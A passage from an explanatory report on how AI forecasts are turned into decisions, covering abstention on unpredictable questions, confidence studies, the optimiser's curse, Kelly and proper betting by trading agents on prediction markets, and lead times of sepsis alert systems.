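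But these probabilities were poor. Their Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. When the models put the chance of a rise between 55% and 65%, prices rose only 35% of the time. The period may partly explain these results, because different models agreed on the direction in 90% of cases and a run of reversed trends would have hurt them all. Either way, Aggarwal's results are a poor example of accurate forecasts followed by bad actions, because the sound judgement was that the question was unpredictable, and the models usually reached it only when prompted.

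In the other domains, the share of questions answered rose from 9% to 35% for cryptocurrency, from 4% to 37% for sport and from 9% to 56% for weather. Aggarwal had no outcomes for sport or weather. The weather panel included a real forecast of rain ten days ahead, which has some predictive value, so a model that repeated it may have been right to answer. Aggarwal, the sole author, saw the first estimate before choosing the margin within which real and false panels would count as equivalent, but released all the models' outputs for others to check.

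### Training a small model to decline

If a model can recognise an unpredictable question when prompted, training might make it do so unprompted. Aggarwal trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unanswerable cases included a panel of useless data. Each of these had a matching case in which the panel provided enough data to answer the question, so the model could not succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

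The trained model answered none of the 40 market questions, whatever data it was given, and still answered the questions that the data could settle. With only 40 cases, its true rate of answering market questions could be as high as 9%. When given two prices, it often requested a web search instead of declining, although no search could reveal a future price. A second stage of training mostly eliminated these requests.

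A model could get the same results by declining every question about the future. To check for this, Aggarwal tested the model on answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set to go off in 25 minutes would ring before the hour, and unanswerable questions about the present, such as whether a die already rolled but covered showed a six. The model declined all the questions about the present and none of those about the future.

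The training worked less reliably when the prompt asked for only a decision and a probability. The trained models then wrote no reasoning and scored 46% to 78% on answerable questions about crypto, sport and weather, compared with 89% to 99% when they had room to reason. Some also stopped declining unpredictable questions and asked for useless searches. In a variant trained on 516 cases, one run answered all 48 of the unpredictable crypto and weather questions, giving a probability each time.

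Aggarwal says the learned restraint holds if and only if the format allows reasoning. But in one run, the model separated answerable from unanswerable questions about as well without reasoning as with it. Reasoning seems to make restraint more dependable, but it doesn't seem strictly necessary. Training also damaged the models' stated probabilities, because every example used either 90% or 10%. In the restricted format, the models' confidence averaged 84% on answerable questions, but they were right 57% of the time.

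### Confidence inside the model

Despite the failures so far, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that models do use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer. They asked GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and estimated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the four options. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, abstaining, and a warning to be careful. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, mostly those on which it had been less confident. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Confidence predicted its choice about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or other measures did.

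To test whether confidence caused the choice, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished confident from unconfident cases in another model, Gemma 3 27B, and added or subtracted it while the model worked. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could and on 7.0% when they raised it. Part of this effect is built into the method, because they defined confidence here as the gap between the model's preference for its best answer and its preference for abstaining. Raising confidence should therefore reduce abstention almost by definition.

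They also told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated level, and varied that level. GPT-4o abstained more as the level rose, though not precisely. When it was 80% confident and the required level was only 46%, it abstained half of the time. Gemma hardly reacted to the same prompt. The researchers tried 20 rewordings, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions when the required level was 100%.

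These findings are compatible with RiskEval's, because a model can compare its confidence with a threshold and still fail to move that threshold when the stakes change. Kumaran and colleagues gave the threshold as a percentage, while RiskEval gave a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. Gemma's sensitivity to wording suggests that a negative result with one prompt may not hold for another, though RiskEval found the same failure in several models and on three benchmarks.

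The experiments also measured confidence in different ways. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and state their confidence, then asked whether they wanted to commit to the answer or abstain. Across four models and two sets of questions, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness. When models chose from labels such as "almost certain", the AUROC was typically 0.13 higher for the decision than for correctness. The difference was typically only 0.02 for the probabilities that the models assigned to their answer options, and these probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

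The difference could arise because models commit whenever their stated confidence is high enough. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the option probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether a model would commit to an answer, but it barely predicted whether the answer was correct. Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect how ready a model is to stand by its answer. This helps explain why applying the abstention rule to stated confidence in RiskEval reduced the losses without producing a positive score. A program that applies the rule would do better to use the option probabilities where they are available, after checking them against results.

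Aggarwal's finding that probabilities barely moved is consistent with this, because those were probabilities of a price rise, not measures of the models' confidence. A model can be completely confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. In the test with different numbers of indicators, Aggarwal also asked models how much of a predictive edge they had, which is closer to asking about readiness to act. These reports did move with the models' actions. On a scale where most answers were low, the average rose from 2 with no indicators to 14 with seven, and the share of questions answered also rose.

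### How often current models guess

Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess when they do not know a fact. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so k is 1. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct.

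Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that in late October 2026 this rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate at medium effort was also 4%, the lowest that Artificial Analysis listed. Developers can lower the rate without making a model less knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

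A high hallucination rate is not always a mistake under this scoring. A model with a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions should answer them all, gaining 20 points in total on average. Its hallucination rate would be 100%, because every response that was not correct would be a wrong answer.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the test, 67, and answers 79% of questions correctly. Those figures imply that it answers about 12% wrongly, which is roughly 57% of the questions it doesn't get right (its hallucination rate). If each wrong answer lost 9 points, the same responses would score about −29 on 100 questions. A model that knew only 60 of the answers and guessed wrongly on 4% of the rest would score about 46. Fable 5.2 might abstain more if the prompt stated the higher penalty, but the older models in RiskEval did not.

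## Choosing among options and deciding how much to stake

A system that has correctly decided to act may still choose the wrong option or stake too much on the right one. Either error can happen even when its estimates are accurate on average.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose an agent compares ten projects that are all worth 0. Its estimates of their value are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average. If each project costs 1 to run, about four times out of five the agent will find one that seems worth the money, and will lose 1 by running it.

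Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It gets worse with more options. The best of three worthless options looks worth 0.85 on average, and the best of thirty looks worth about 2. The effect shrinks, but only slowly, as the true differences between options grow. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports a simulation with three options whose true values were one standard deviation of error apart. The decision-maker picked the best option 73% of the time, but the chosen option was still worth 0.54 less than its estimate on average. The original paper gave this figure as 0.22 because of an error in the simulation.

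The curse also affects plans made of many small choices. If a planner picks the better-looking of two equally good options, its estimate for the winner is about 0.56 too high on average. Over a thousand such choices, these errors add up because they tend to go in the same direction. As Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse*, the choices themselves may be sensible, but it is a mistake to trust the sum of the estimates.

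### Unbiased estimates and calibrated ones

Estimates are unbiased if repeated estimates of the same option average out to its true value. They are calibrated if, among all options with the same estimate, the true values average out to that estimate. The ten estimates above are unbiased but badly calibrated, since an option estimated at 1.5 is worth 0.

The cure is to shrink each estimate towards what such options are usually worth. If true values have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the estimate x has an error with standard deviation s, then the shrunk estimate is

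μ + b(x − μ), where b = τ²/(τ² + s²).

This is the average true value of options with estimate x, assuming that the true values and the errors follow bell curves. In the example, all the projects are worth the same, so τ and b are 0 and every estimate shrinks to 0. If the projects' true values instead varied around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, b would be one half. The project with the highest estimate out of ten would then have an estimate of 2.2 and a true value of 1.1 on average, which matches the formula. The formula still holds after the agent has chosen, because the choice depends only on the estimates, which the formula already takes into account.

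*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) argues that anyone who looks only at the most striking results needs shrinkage to reduce bias, although statisticians often describe shrinkage as accepting some bias in return for less noise.

Shrinking can also change which option is best. Suppose that true values again vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. One option is estimated at 3 with an error of 2, and another at 1.5 with an error of 0.5. The estimates shrink to 0.6 and 1.2, so the agent should choose the second option. If every estimate has the same error, shrinking leaves the order unchanged and matters only for deciding whether the winner is worth pursuing and how much to commit to it. *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly finds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to pick the right option or to know its value.

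Companies face this problem whenever they test many changes and launch the winners. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments selected for launch often have inflated results, and that shrinkage reduced this bias at Meta. AI developers face the same problem when they choose between prompts. *SAGE* (2026) describes an automatic system that repeatedly tests several versions of a prompt and keeps the one with the largest measured gain. The measured gains added up to 29.4%, which *SAGE* itself calls too optimistic. The correction was large because the noise in each measurement was larger than the real differences between prompts.

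The formula needs a reasonable value for τ, which usually comes from records of how earlier options turned out. An agent without such records has to guess how far to shrink its estimates.

### The Kelly rule

An agent that has chosen a good bet must still decide how much to stake. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 50 cents implies a probability of about 50%. If a contract costs q and the event has probability p, the Kelly rule says to stake this share of one's money:

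(p − q)/(1 − q).

Under the Kelly criterion, a bettor with a 55% chance of winning at even odds should stake 10% of their money. The rule maximises the average logarithm of wealth, which determines how fast money grows over a long series of bets. Gains and losses multiply, so a 30% gain followed by a 30% loss leaves only 91% of the original sum.

The following table shows what happens to £100 after 100 bets at even odds, if the true chance is 55% and the bettor wins 55 of them:

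| Believed chance | Rule | Stake on each bet | Final sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Kelly | 10% | £165 |
| 60% | Kelly | 20% | £99 |
| 65% | Kelly | 30% | £20 |
| 65% | Quarter of Kelly | 7.5% | £160 |

All four bettors are on the right side of every bet. Overestimating the chance of winning by five percentage points wipes out the growth, and overestimating by ten loses most of the money. Yet each 30% stake has a positive expected profit, equal to 3% of the bettor's money. Averaged over a huge number of such bettors, £100 would grow to about £1,900, but only because a few lucky ones would become enormously rich.

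Staking a quarter of the Kelly amount has the same effect as moving the forecast three-quarters of the way to the market price and staking the full amount. If the market price is 50%, a bettor who believes 65% and stakes a quarter of Kelly bets exactly as much as one who believes 53.75% and stakes full Kelly. The smaller stake protects against the optimiser's curse, because a bettor who looks for the largest gaps between forecast and price will find many of the forecast's largest errors.

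Staking a quarter of Kelly reduces gains when the bettor's estimate is accurate. A bettor who correctly believes the chance of winning is 55% ends with £124, instead of £165 with full Kelly stakes. The smaller stakes still lose money when the bet is on the wrong side. If the bettor believes the chance is 65% but it is really 45%, quarter-Kelly stakes turn £100 into £36 after 45 wins in 100 bets.

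### Forecasts as good as the market's

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which language models forecast events traded on Kalshi, an American prediction market. They gave 23 models the same news and prices for each of 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sport. To measure the forecasts' economic value, they simulated betting $1 in every market on whichever side was better value according to the model's forecast.

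GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market's prices, 0.184 against 0.187 (lower is better). But the model got back only 94.3 cents for each dollar it staked, and no model broke even.

This is weak evidence that good forecasts were wasted. The difference of 0.003 is well within the margin of error, so GPT-5 was about as accurate as the market. Matching the market isn't enough to make money, because a trader also pays fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. Using the market's own probabilities as the forecast returned 89.9 cents, which suggests that trading costs explain much of the loss. The staking rule also required a bet on every market, and the stake didn't depend on how much the model and the price disagreed.

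### When a better forecast still loses

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, ask which staking rules guarantee a profit to someone who forecasts better than the market. They give an example with three possible outcomes in which the Kelly rule fails. In the last two columns, a negative number means selling shares:

| Outcome | True chance | Market price | Forecast | Shares under Kelly | Shares under proper betting |
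|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $0.80 | 64% | 0.80 | −0.32 |
| B | 10% | $0.10 | 32% | 3.20 | 0.44 |
| C | 80% | $0.10 | 4% | 0.40 | −0.12 |

The forecast is more accurate than the market prices, with a total squared error of 0.918 versus 0.980. With several outcomes, the Kelly rule divides the whole bankroll in proportion to the forecast, so a bettor with $1 spends 64 cents on A, 32 on B and 4 on C. But the expected payout is only 72 cents, a loss of 28%.

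The forecast in this example gives a 4% chance to an outcome that happens 80% of the time, which is even worse than the market's 10%. Under the log loss, which punishes such errors heavily, the forecast scores 2.73, worse than the market's 2.09. A Kelly bettor's long-run growth depends on this comparison. The example shows that "better than the market" can mean different things under different scores, and that a staking rule has to match the score.

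Gu and colleagues call the matching rule proper betting. For the Brier score, the bettor holds shares in proportion to the forecast minus the price, buying where the difference is positive and selling where it is negative. They prove that

expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

The score gap is how much better the forecast scores than the price. The divergence measures how far apart the two are, which for the Brier score is the sum of their squared differences. The liquidity loss is the extra cost when large orders move the price against the buyer. In the example, the score gap is 0.062 and the divergence is 0.078, so the expected profit is 14 cents if orders don't move the price. Most of that profit comes from selling A, which the forecaster correctly considers overpriced.

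A forecaster who beats the market on the chosen score is therefore guaranteed a positive expected profit, as long as the divergence covers the liquidity loss. Gu and colleagues also prove that proper betting is essentially the only rule with this guarantee. Any rule that differs from it in more than scale will, in some situation, lose on average even though the forecast is better than the market.

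Because of the divergence term, a forecaster can profit while being less accurate than the market. If an event's true probability is 60%, the market's estimate is 50% and the forecaster's is 90%, the forecaster is much further off. But both the forecast and the true probability are above the market's estimate, so betting on the event makes money on average.

However, the theorem doesn't cover how much of one's money to risk. A Kelly bettor who believed the 90% figure would stake 80% of the bankroll each time and typically lose about a quarter of it per bet. Someone who scaled a proper bet up to the same size would typically lose just as much. Kelly betting is designed for long-run growth when the probabilities are right. Proper betting makes the expected profit positive even when they are wrong, as long as they are better than the market's. A trader needs a rule for dividing money between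 bets and a separate limit on the total staked.

### Eighteen forecasters and a live account

Gu and colleagues applied several staking rules to 94,453 past forecasts from 18 combinations of model and prompt. These are some of the results for the Brier version of proper betting, as percentages of the money staked:

| Forecaster | Score gap | Divergence | Return | 95% interval for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
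| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt B) | 11.7 | 27.2 | 38.9% | 27.4% to 50.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 29.0% | 16.7% to 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.9 | 15.9 | 26.7% | 14.4% to 41.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (prompt B) | −15.4 | 32.2 | 16.8% | 2.3% to 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | 64.8 | −0.2% | −7.8% to 7.3% |

Five of the 18 forecasters were more accurate than the market, and all five returned more than 25%. GPT-5.5 with one prompt also made a profit, despite being less accurate than the market. The staking rule mattered a great deal, since the top three in the table would have made only 2% to 9% by placing equal bets on every market. The simulation assumed that any amount could be traded at the quoted price, so real returns would have been lower.

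Under the Kelly rule, 17 of the 18 forecasters lost almost everything, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 1,250%. Gu and colleagues attribute the losses to Kelly's sensitivity to forecast errors, but their formula may also have contributed. As printed, it divides by 1 − q for every bet, where q is the market price, but for a bet against an event it should divide by q. If the price is 90 cents and the forecast is 80%, the correct stake against the event is 11% of the bankroll, but the printed formula gives 100%. They also mention borrowing when the stake exceeds the bankroll, which never happens with the correct formula. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about correct Kelly betting, and weaker still about quarter stakes.

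In April and May 2026, they also gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi with the Brier rule. The agent updated its forecasts and adjusted its holdings every two hours. After 26 days it had $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain would have been 24%. The researchers attributed about 72 of the 80 percentage points to the score gap, meaning the agent forecast better than the market, and 8 to divergence.

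In one trade, for example, the agent bet on whether the US president would sign any executive orders between 19 and 25 April. It noticed that an order in the news had been signed on 18 April, just before the period began. It cut its forecast from about 77% to 31% while the price was still 66 cents, bet against a signing and made $19.23.

The pilot shows that the method can work on a small scale despite fees and unfilled orders. But it covers only one model for less than a month, and a $200 account, unlike a large fund, can buy contracts without moving the price.

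### Six models with $10,000 each

A longer test with real money went badly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. The models searched the web, chose their own stakes and traded every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost money:

| Model | Return on Kalshi | Settled bets won | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | 361 |
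| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | −20.0% | 51.9% | 424 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | 452 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | 886 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | 664 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | 129 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that forecast accuracy mattered most. The best predictor of a model's result was how often its first bet on a market was right, followed by whether it staked more when it was right and less when it was unsure. The amount of research made no visible difference.

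This ranking of causes rests on six models, and 71% to 97% of their settled bets were about the weather. The share of bets won is also a rough measure of accuracy, because winning 30% of the time is very profitable at a price of 10 cents but loses heavily at 60. GLM-4.7 won fewer than a third of its settled bets and still lost the least. But the two models that lost the most also won the smallest shares of their bets, which fits with bad forecasts causing much of the losses.

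The same models also traded on Polymarket, another exchange, for the last four weeks, and lost only 1.1% on average. They could search for markets there, whereas on Kalshi they had a fixed list. Zhang and colleagues cannot tell whether the models did better by choosing better markets or by finding better prices. The models may also have simply risked less. One of the six made no trades, and GLM-4.7 lost just 0.09% while winning about one in ten of its settled bets, which would be hard to do with large stakes.

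The Kalshi results also show a danger of the simple Kelly formula, which sizes each bet as if it were the only one. Grok 4.20 was 15.5% ahead on 6 February, but on 11 February several related bets settled against it at once, and it lost 9% of its account in about five hours. Five separate stakes of 10% may each be sensible, but if all five win or lose together, they amount to a single stake of 50%. With a 55% chance of winning at even odds, repeatedly staking 50% would typically shrink the account by more than 8% each time.

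### The same forecasts under five rules

*Beyond Forecasting* replayed 58 past trading opportunities for Raven-Agent, a system that trades on Polymarket, with the same forecasts and prices under five rules:

| Rule | Trades | Brier score of traded forecasts | Return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every apparent bargain | 58 | 0.329 | −10.7% | −24.7% to 3.2% |
| Stake in proportion to forecast minus price | 58 | 0.329 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
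| $10 if forecast minus price is above 5 points | 48 | 0.302 | −9.3% | −25.1% to 6.8% |
| $10 on trades that pass Raven-Agent's checks | 42 | 0.258 | −4.7% | −20.6% to 11.5% |
| Raven-Agent's checks and its own stakes | 42 | 0.258 | 15.9% | 3.8% to 30.0% |

Raven-Agent stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount, subject to limits. It also ranks trades higher if they settle soon, so that money isn't tied up for months.

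The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Even the 42 forecasts that passed the checks scored slightly worse than 0.25. The replay therefore shows that the rule can make a large difference, but it does not show that bad rules were producing poor results from good forecasts. The sample is small, and the intervals treat the trades as independent even though some may have depended on the same news. A larger replay of 132 trades used fixed stakes rather than quarter-Kelly stakes and returned 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to 16.1%.

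The second rule is close to the Brier version of proper betting, which did well for Gu and colleagues. The difference in results probably comes from the forecasts. Staking more on larger disagreements with the market multiplies gains if those disagreements are informative, but also losses if they are mostly errors. Gu and colleagues found the same in a simulation with artificial forecasters, where the Brier rule was best for those more accurate than the market, while a rule whose stakes grow more slowly lost less for those less accurate.

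One of Raven-Agent's recommendations shows how the optimiser's curse can affect a bet. On 20 March 2026, the system scanned 1,544 markets, studied 12 and recommended three. One was a bet that oil would *not* reach $100 a barrel by the end of the month, which the market put at 34.6% and the system at 82%. The system got there mainly by lowering the market's estimate that oil would reach $100, citing the settlement rules, the short time left and a lack of evidence for a large price rise, all of which other traders could also see. Because this 47-point gap was picked from more than a thousand markets, it is more likely than most to be the system's own mistake. Full Kelly would have staked 72.5% of the bankroll on the forecast, and quarter Kelly 18.1%.

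### Limits that the model cannot override

Raven-Agent passes each proposed order to ordinary code that applies five hard constraints, which the language model cannot change:

- a maximum stake for each trade
- a maximum for all open trades together
- a maximum for all contracts that depend on the same event
- a stop-loss, which closes a position once it has lost a set share of its cost
- a freeze on new trades once the account has fallen a set distance from its peak

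The code also rejects orders based on old data and records why it refused each order. The limit per event restricts some of the related bets that hurt Grok 4.20, but not bets on separate events that share a cause, such as temperatures in two neighbouring cities.

Prediction Arena had a similar but simpler safeguard. Its code stopped models from putting more than 15% of their account into one market or spending money they didn't have. *Beyond Forecasting* interprets the results to mean that only these coded limits held and that the models often ignored the advice on risk in their prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe oversized bets and badly timed exits, but they gave every model the same advice, so they could not measure its effect.

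The case for hard constraints rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. A 15% cap prevents an agent from losing more than 15% of its account in one market, however confident or mistaken the model is. It would have blocked the garbled command in *KellyBench* that staked 98% of an agent's money on one football match. But no study here compares the same agent with and without such limits. The Raven-Agent replay combines them with checks on data quality and confidence, so it doesn't isolate their effect. It also didn't test the stop-loss, because it held positions until they settled whenever possible.

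Caps also cannot make a losing strategy profitable. The six models on Kalshi stayed within their caps and still lost 16% to 31% through many smaller bets. A cap also reduces profits when the model is right. If a contract costs 60 cents and the true chance is 90%, the Kelly formula would stake 75% of the account, five times what Prediction Arena allowed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. A cap makes most sense when nobody has yet shown that the model's confident forecasts are reliable.

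### Better forecasters since then

AI forecasting has improved quickly since the models in Prediction Arena traded. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In December 2026, Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. The gap was 20 points in spring 2025.

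Trading results have only partly kept up with forecasting accuracy. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made profits in simulation, a clear advance on Prophet Arena, where no model broke even. But the only live profit of any size described here came from a $200 account, and the four models that forecast the 2026 World Cup were no more accurate than the betting market. Making money is harder than matching professional forecasters, because a trader has to beat a price that already reflects what other forecasters know, and by enough to cover trading costs. Even the five forecasters that beat the market in Gu and colleagues' data beat it by only 0.003 to 0.008 on the Brier score. With an advantage this small, a trader's profit depends heavily on which bets they choose and how much they stake.

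## Getting the timing right

A correct prediction can reach the right person, and that person can choose the right action, and it can still be too late. Lead time is the time between a correct prediction and the moment after which acting no longer helps. The steps in between use some of it up:

usable time = lead time − (noticing + deciding + executing + taking effect).

Suppose that at 10 p.m. a forecast correctly warns a council that its roads will freeze at 4 a.m. The warning goes to an inbox that the duty officer checks at midnight. Getting a manager's approval takes an hour, calling in drivers and salting the roads takes three hours, and the salt needs half an hour to work. Including the two-hour wait before the officer checks the inbox, the response takes six and a half hours, so the salt starts working at 4:30 a.m., half an hour after the roads freeze.

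A better model that gave the same warning at 9 p.m. would not help, because the officer would still read it at midnight. Phoning the officer would save two hours.

Rolnick and Weissman, in *Early Warning Systems*, apply similar reasoning to hospital alerts. If a hospital wants to give antibiotics within three hours of an illness first becoming recognisable, and staff need half an hour to respond, an alert has to come within two and a half hours of that point. They suggest giving a correct alert less credit the later it comes. It would count as 1 at the start of this window, 0.6 after an hour and 0 at the end.

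Two systems can each be right in half of their alerts and still differ greatly in usefulness because of when the alerts arrive. One might alert staff an hour before an illness is recognisable, and the other more than a day afterwards, when every patient it flags is already on treatment. But a late alert can still be valuable if staff have missed the illness.

### Alerts that repeat what doctors already suspect

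Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes record software for hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied version 1 of the model in two county emergency departments in Houston. Across 145,885 visits in 2023, the median lead time between an alert and the start of sepsis was 0 minutes, and about half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun.

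Missed cases were a bigger problem than late alerts. Of the 5,433 visits that involved sepsis, 3,180 had no alert at all, about 1,130 had one too late, and about the same number had one beforehand. If every late alert had come early, the share of cases with advance warning would have risen from 21% to 41%. Most alerts were also false alarms, since only 7.6% were followed by sepsis within six hours.

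A model like this can look accurate because it detects that doctors already suspect sepsis. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a test for lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen), fluids or antibiotics. These orders go into the patient's record, which supplies the model's inputs, and the risk score rises. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They scored version 1 three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions:

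| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order that suggested treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. Predictions made before those orders were no better than guessing.

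Some of the drop has other causes. Records contain less information early in a stay, which makes any prediction harder. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments and patients' histories but no doctors' orders. When they discarded predictions made after the first order, its AUROC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The scoring method may also have contributed, because it used each patient's highest score. Patients without sepsis often had days to reach a high score, while half of those with sepsis met the criteria within five hours.

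### How much warning version 2 gives

Epic released version 2 in 2022 to address these problems, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They took the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as the moment when clinicians recognised sepsis. The lead times cover only patients whom the model correctly flagged:

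| Health system | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median lead before clinicians | Middle half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 7.1 hours | 2.4 to 15.1 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 3.4 hours | 0.0 to 42.6 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 1.4 hours | 0.6 to 5.2 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 3.2 hours | 0.5 to 13.4 |

Version 2's predictions reflect more than clinicians' suspicions. Its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised sepsis.

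Michigan had the lowest AUROC but the longest lead time, probably because its patients typically developed sepsis later. The median onset was 8.7 hours after arrival at Michigan and 3.7 hours at Emory. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases also began in the emergency department, so no model could have given most of those patients seven hours' warning. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a model's AUROC how much warning the model will give.

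Many patients with sepsis got no warning. Wong and colleagues set the threshold so that the model flagged 60% of cases before onset. They also excluded patients without a blood count who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model flagged only about 42% of all cases before onset.

The alerts were live during the study, so they could shorten the recorded lead times. If an alert at noon prompts a doctor to order a culture at two, the recorded lead is two hours. Without the alert, the doctor might not have ordered the culture until five, which would make the model's real lead over an unaided doctor five hours. The study also counted only patients who eventually got cultures and antibiotics. This excluded anyone whose sepsis the staff never treated, although these patients might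 gain most from an alert.

Researchers often measure lead time from the onset of sepsis, which may be the wrong moment. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, showed 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many models learn to predict. Version 2's median lead before that onset was 1.9 hours at Emory and 4.2 hours at MetroHealth. If the seven-hour figure applied there, a typical correct warning would come hours after treatment should have started. However, that figure is based on only eight written cases, and clinicians answering a survey about sepsis may suspect it sooner than they would on a ward.

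### Two systems linked to fewer deaths

Staff responded more often to alerts from TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts at five hospitals, and that clinicians entered an assessment for 89% of them. They did so within an hour for 53% and within three hours for 73%. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system using Epic's model acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023.

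Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at the five hospitals whom TREWS had identified before anyone gave them antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than among the other patients, after adjustment for differences between them.

Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so the result is about quick confirmation, not the effect of having TREWS. A doctor can confirm an alert sooner when the symptoms are typical or the ward is quiet, and either could itself help a patient survive. Statistical adjustment can account for these factors only if the hospital recorded them.

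COMPOSER, a system used in two San Diego emergency departments, sends its alerts to nurses, who decide whether to call a doctor. Alerts get noticed sooner this way because nurses open patients' records often, while a doctor with 15 to 20 patients may not open the right one for some time. COMPOSER also makes no prediction when a patient is too unlike those it was trained on, which reduces false alarms.

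*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared the 705 days before COMPOSER's introduction with the 145 days after it. In the later period, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model of earlier trends had predicted 11.4%, so the estimated benefit was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5). But the actual rate before COMPOSER was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from a predicted rise in the death rate that did not happen. The improvement was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

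Faster antibiotics can explain only part of the lower death rate. By three hours after the onset of severe sepsis, 84.6% of patients had received antibiotics, compared with a predicted 82.8%. Even if all those extra patients would otherwise have died, that accounts for only 1.8 percentage points. Other treatment also improved, including fluids for patients with low blood pressure, and some patients may have received antibiotics sooner within the three hours. Introducing a new system may also have made staff more alert to sepsis for a few months.

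### What the randomised trials found

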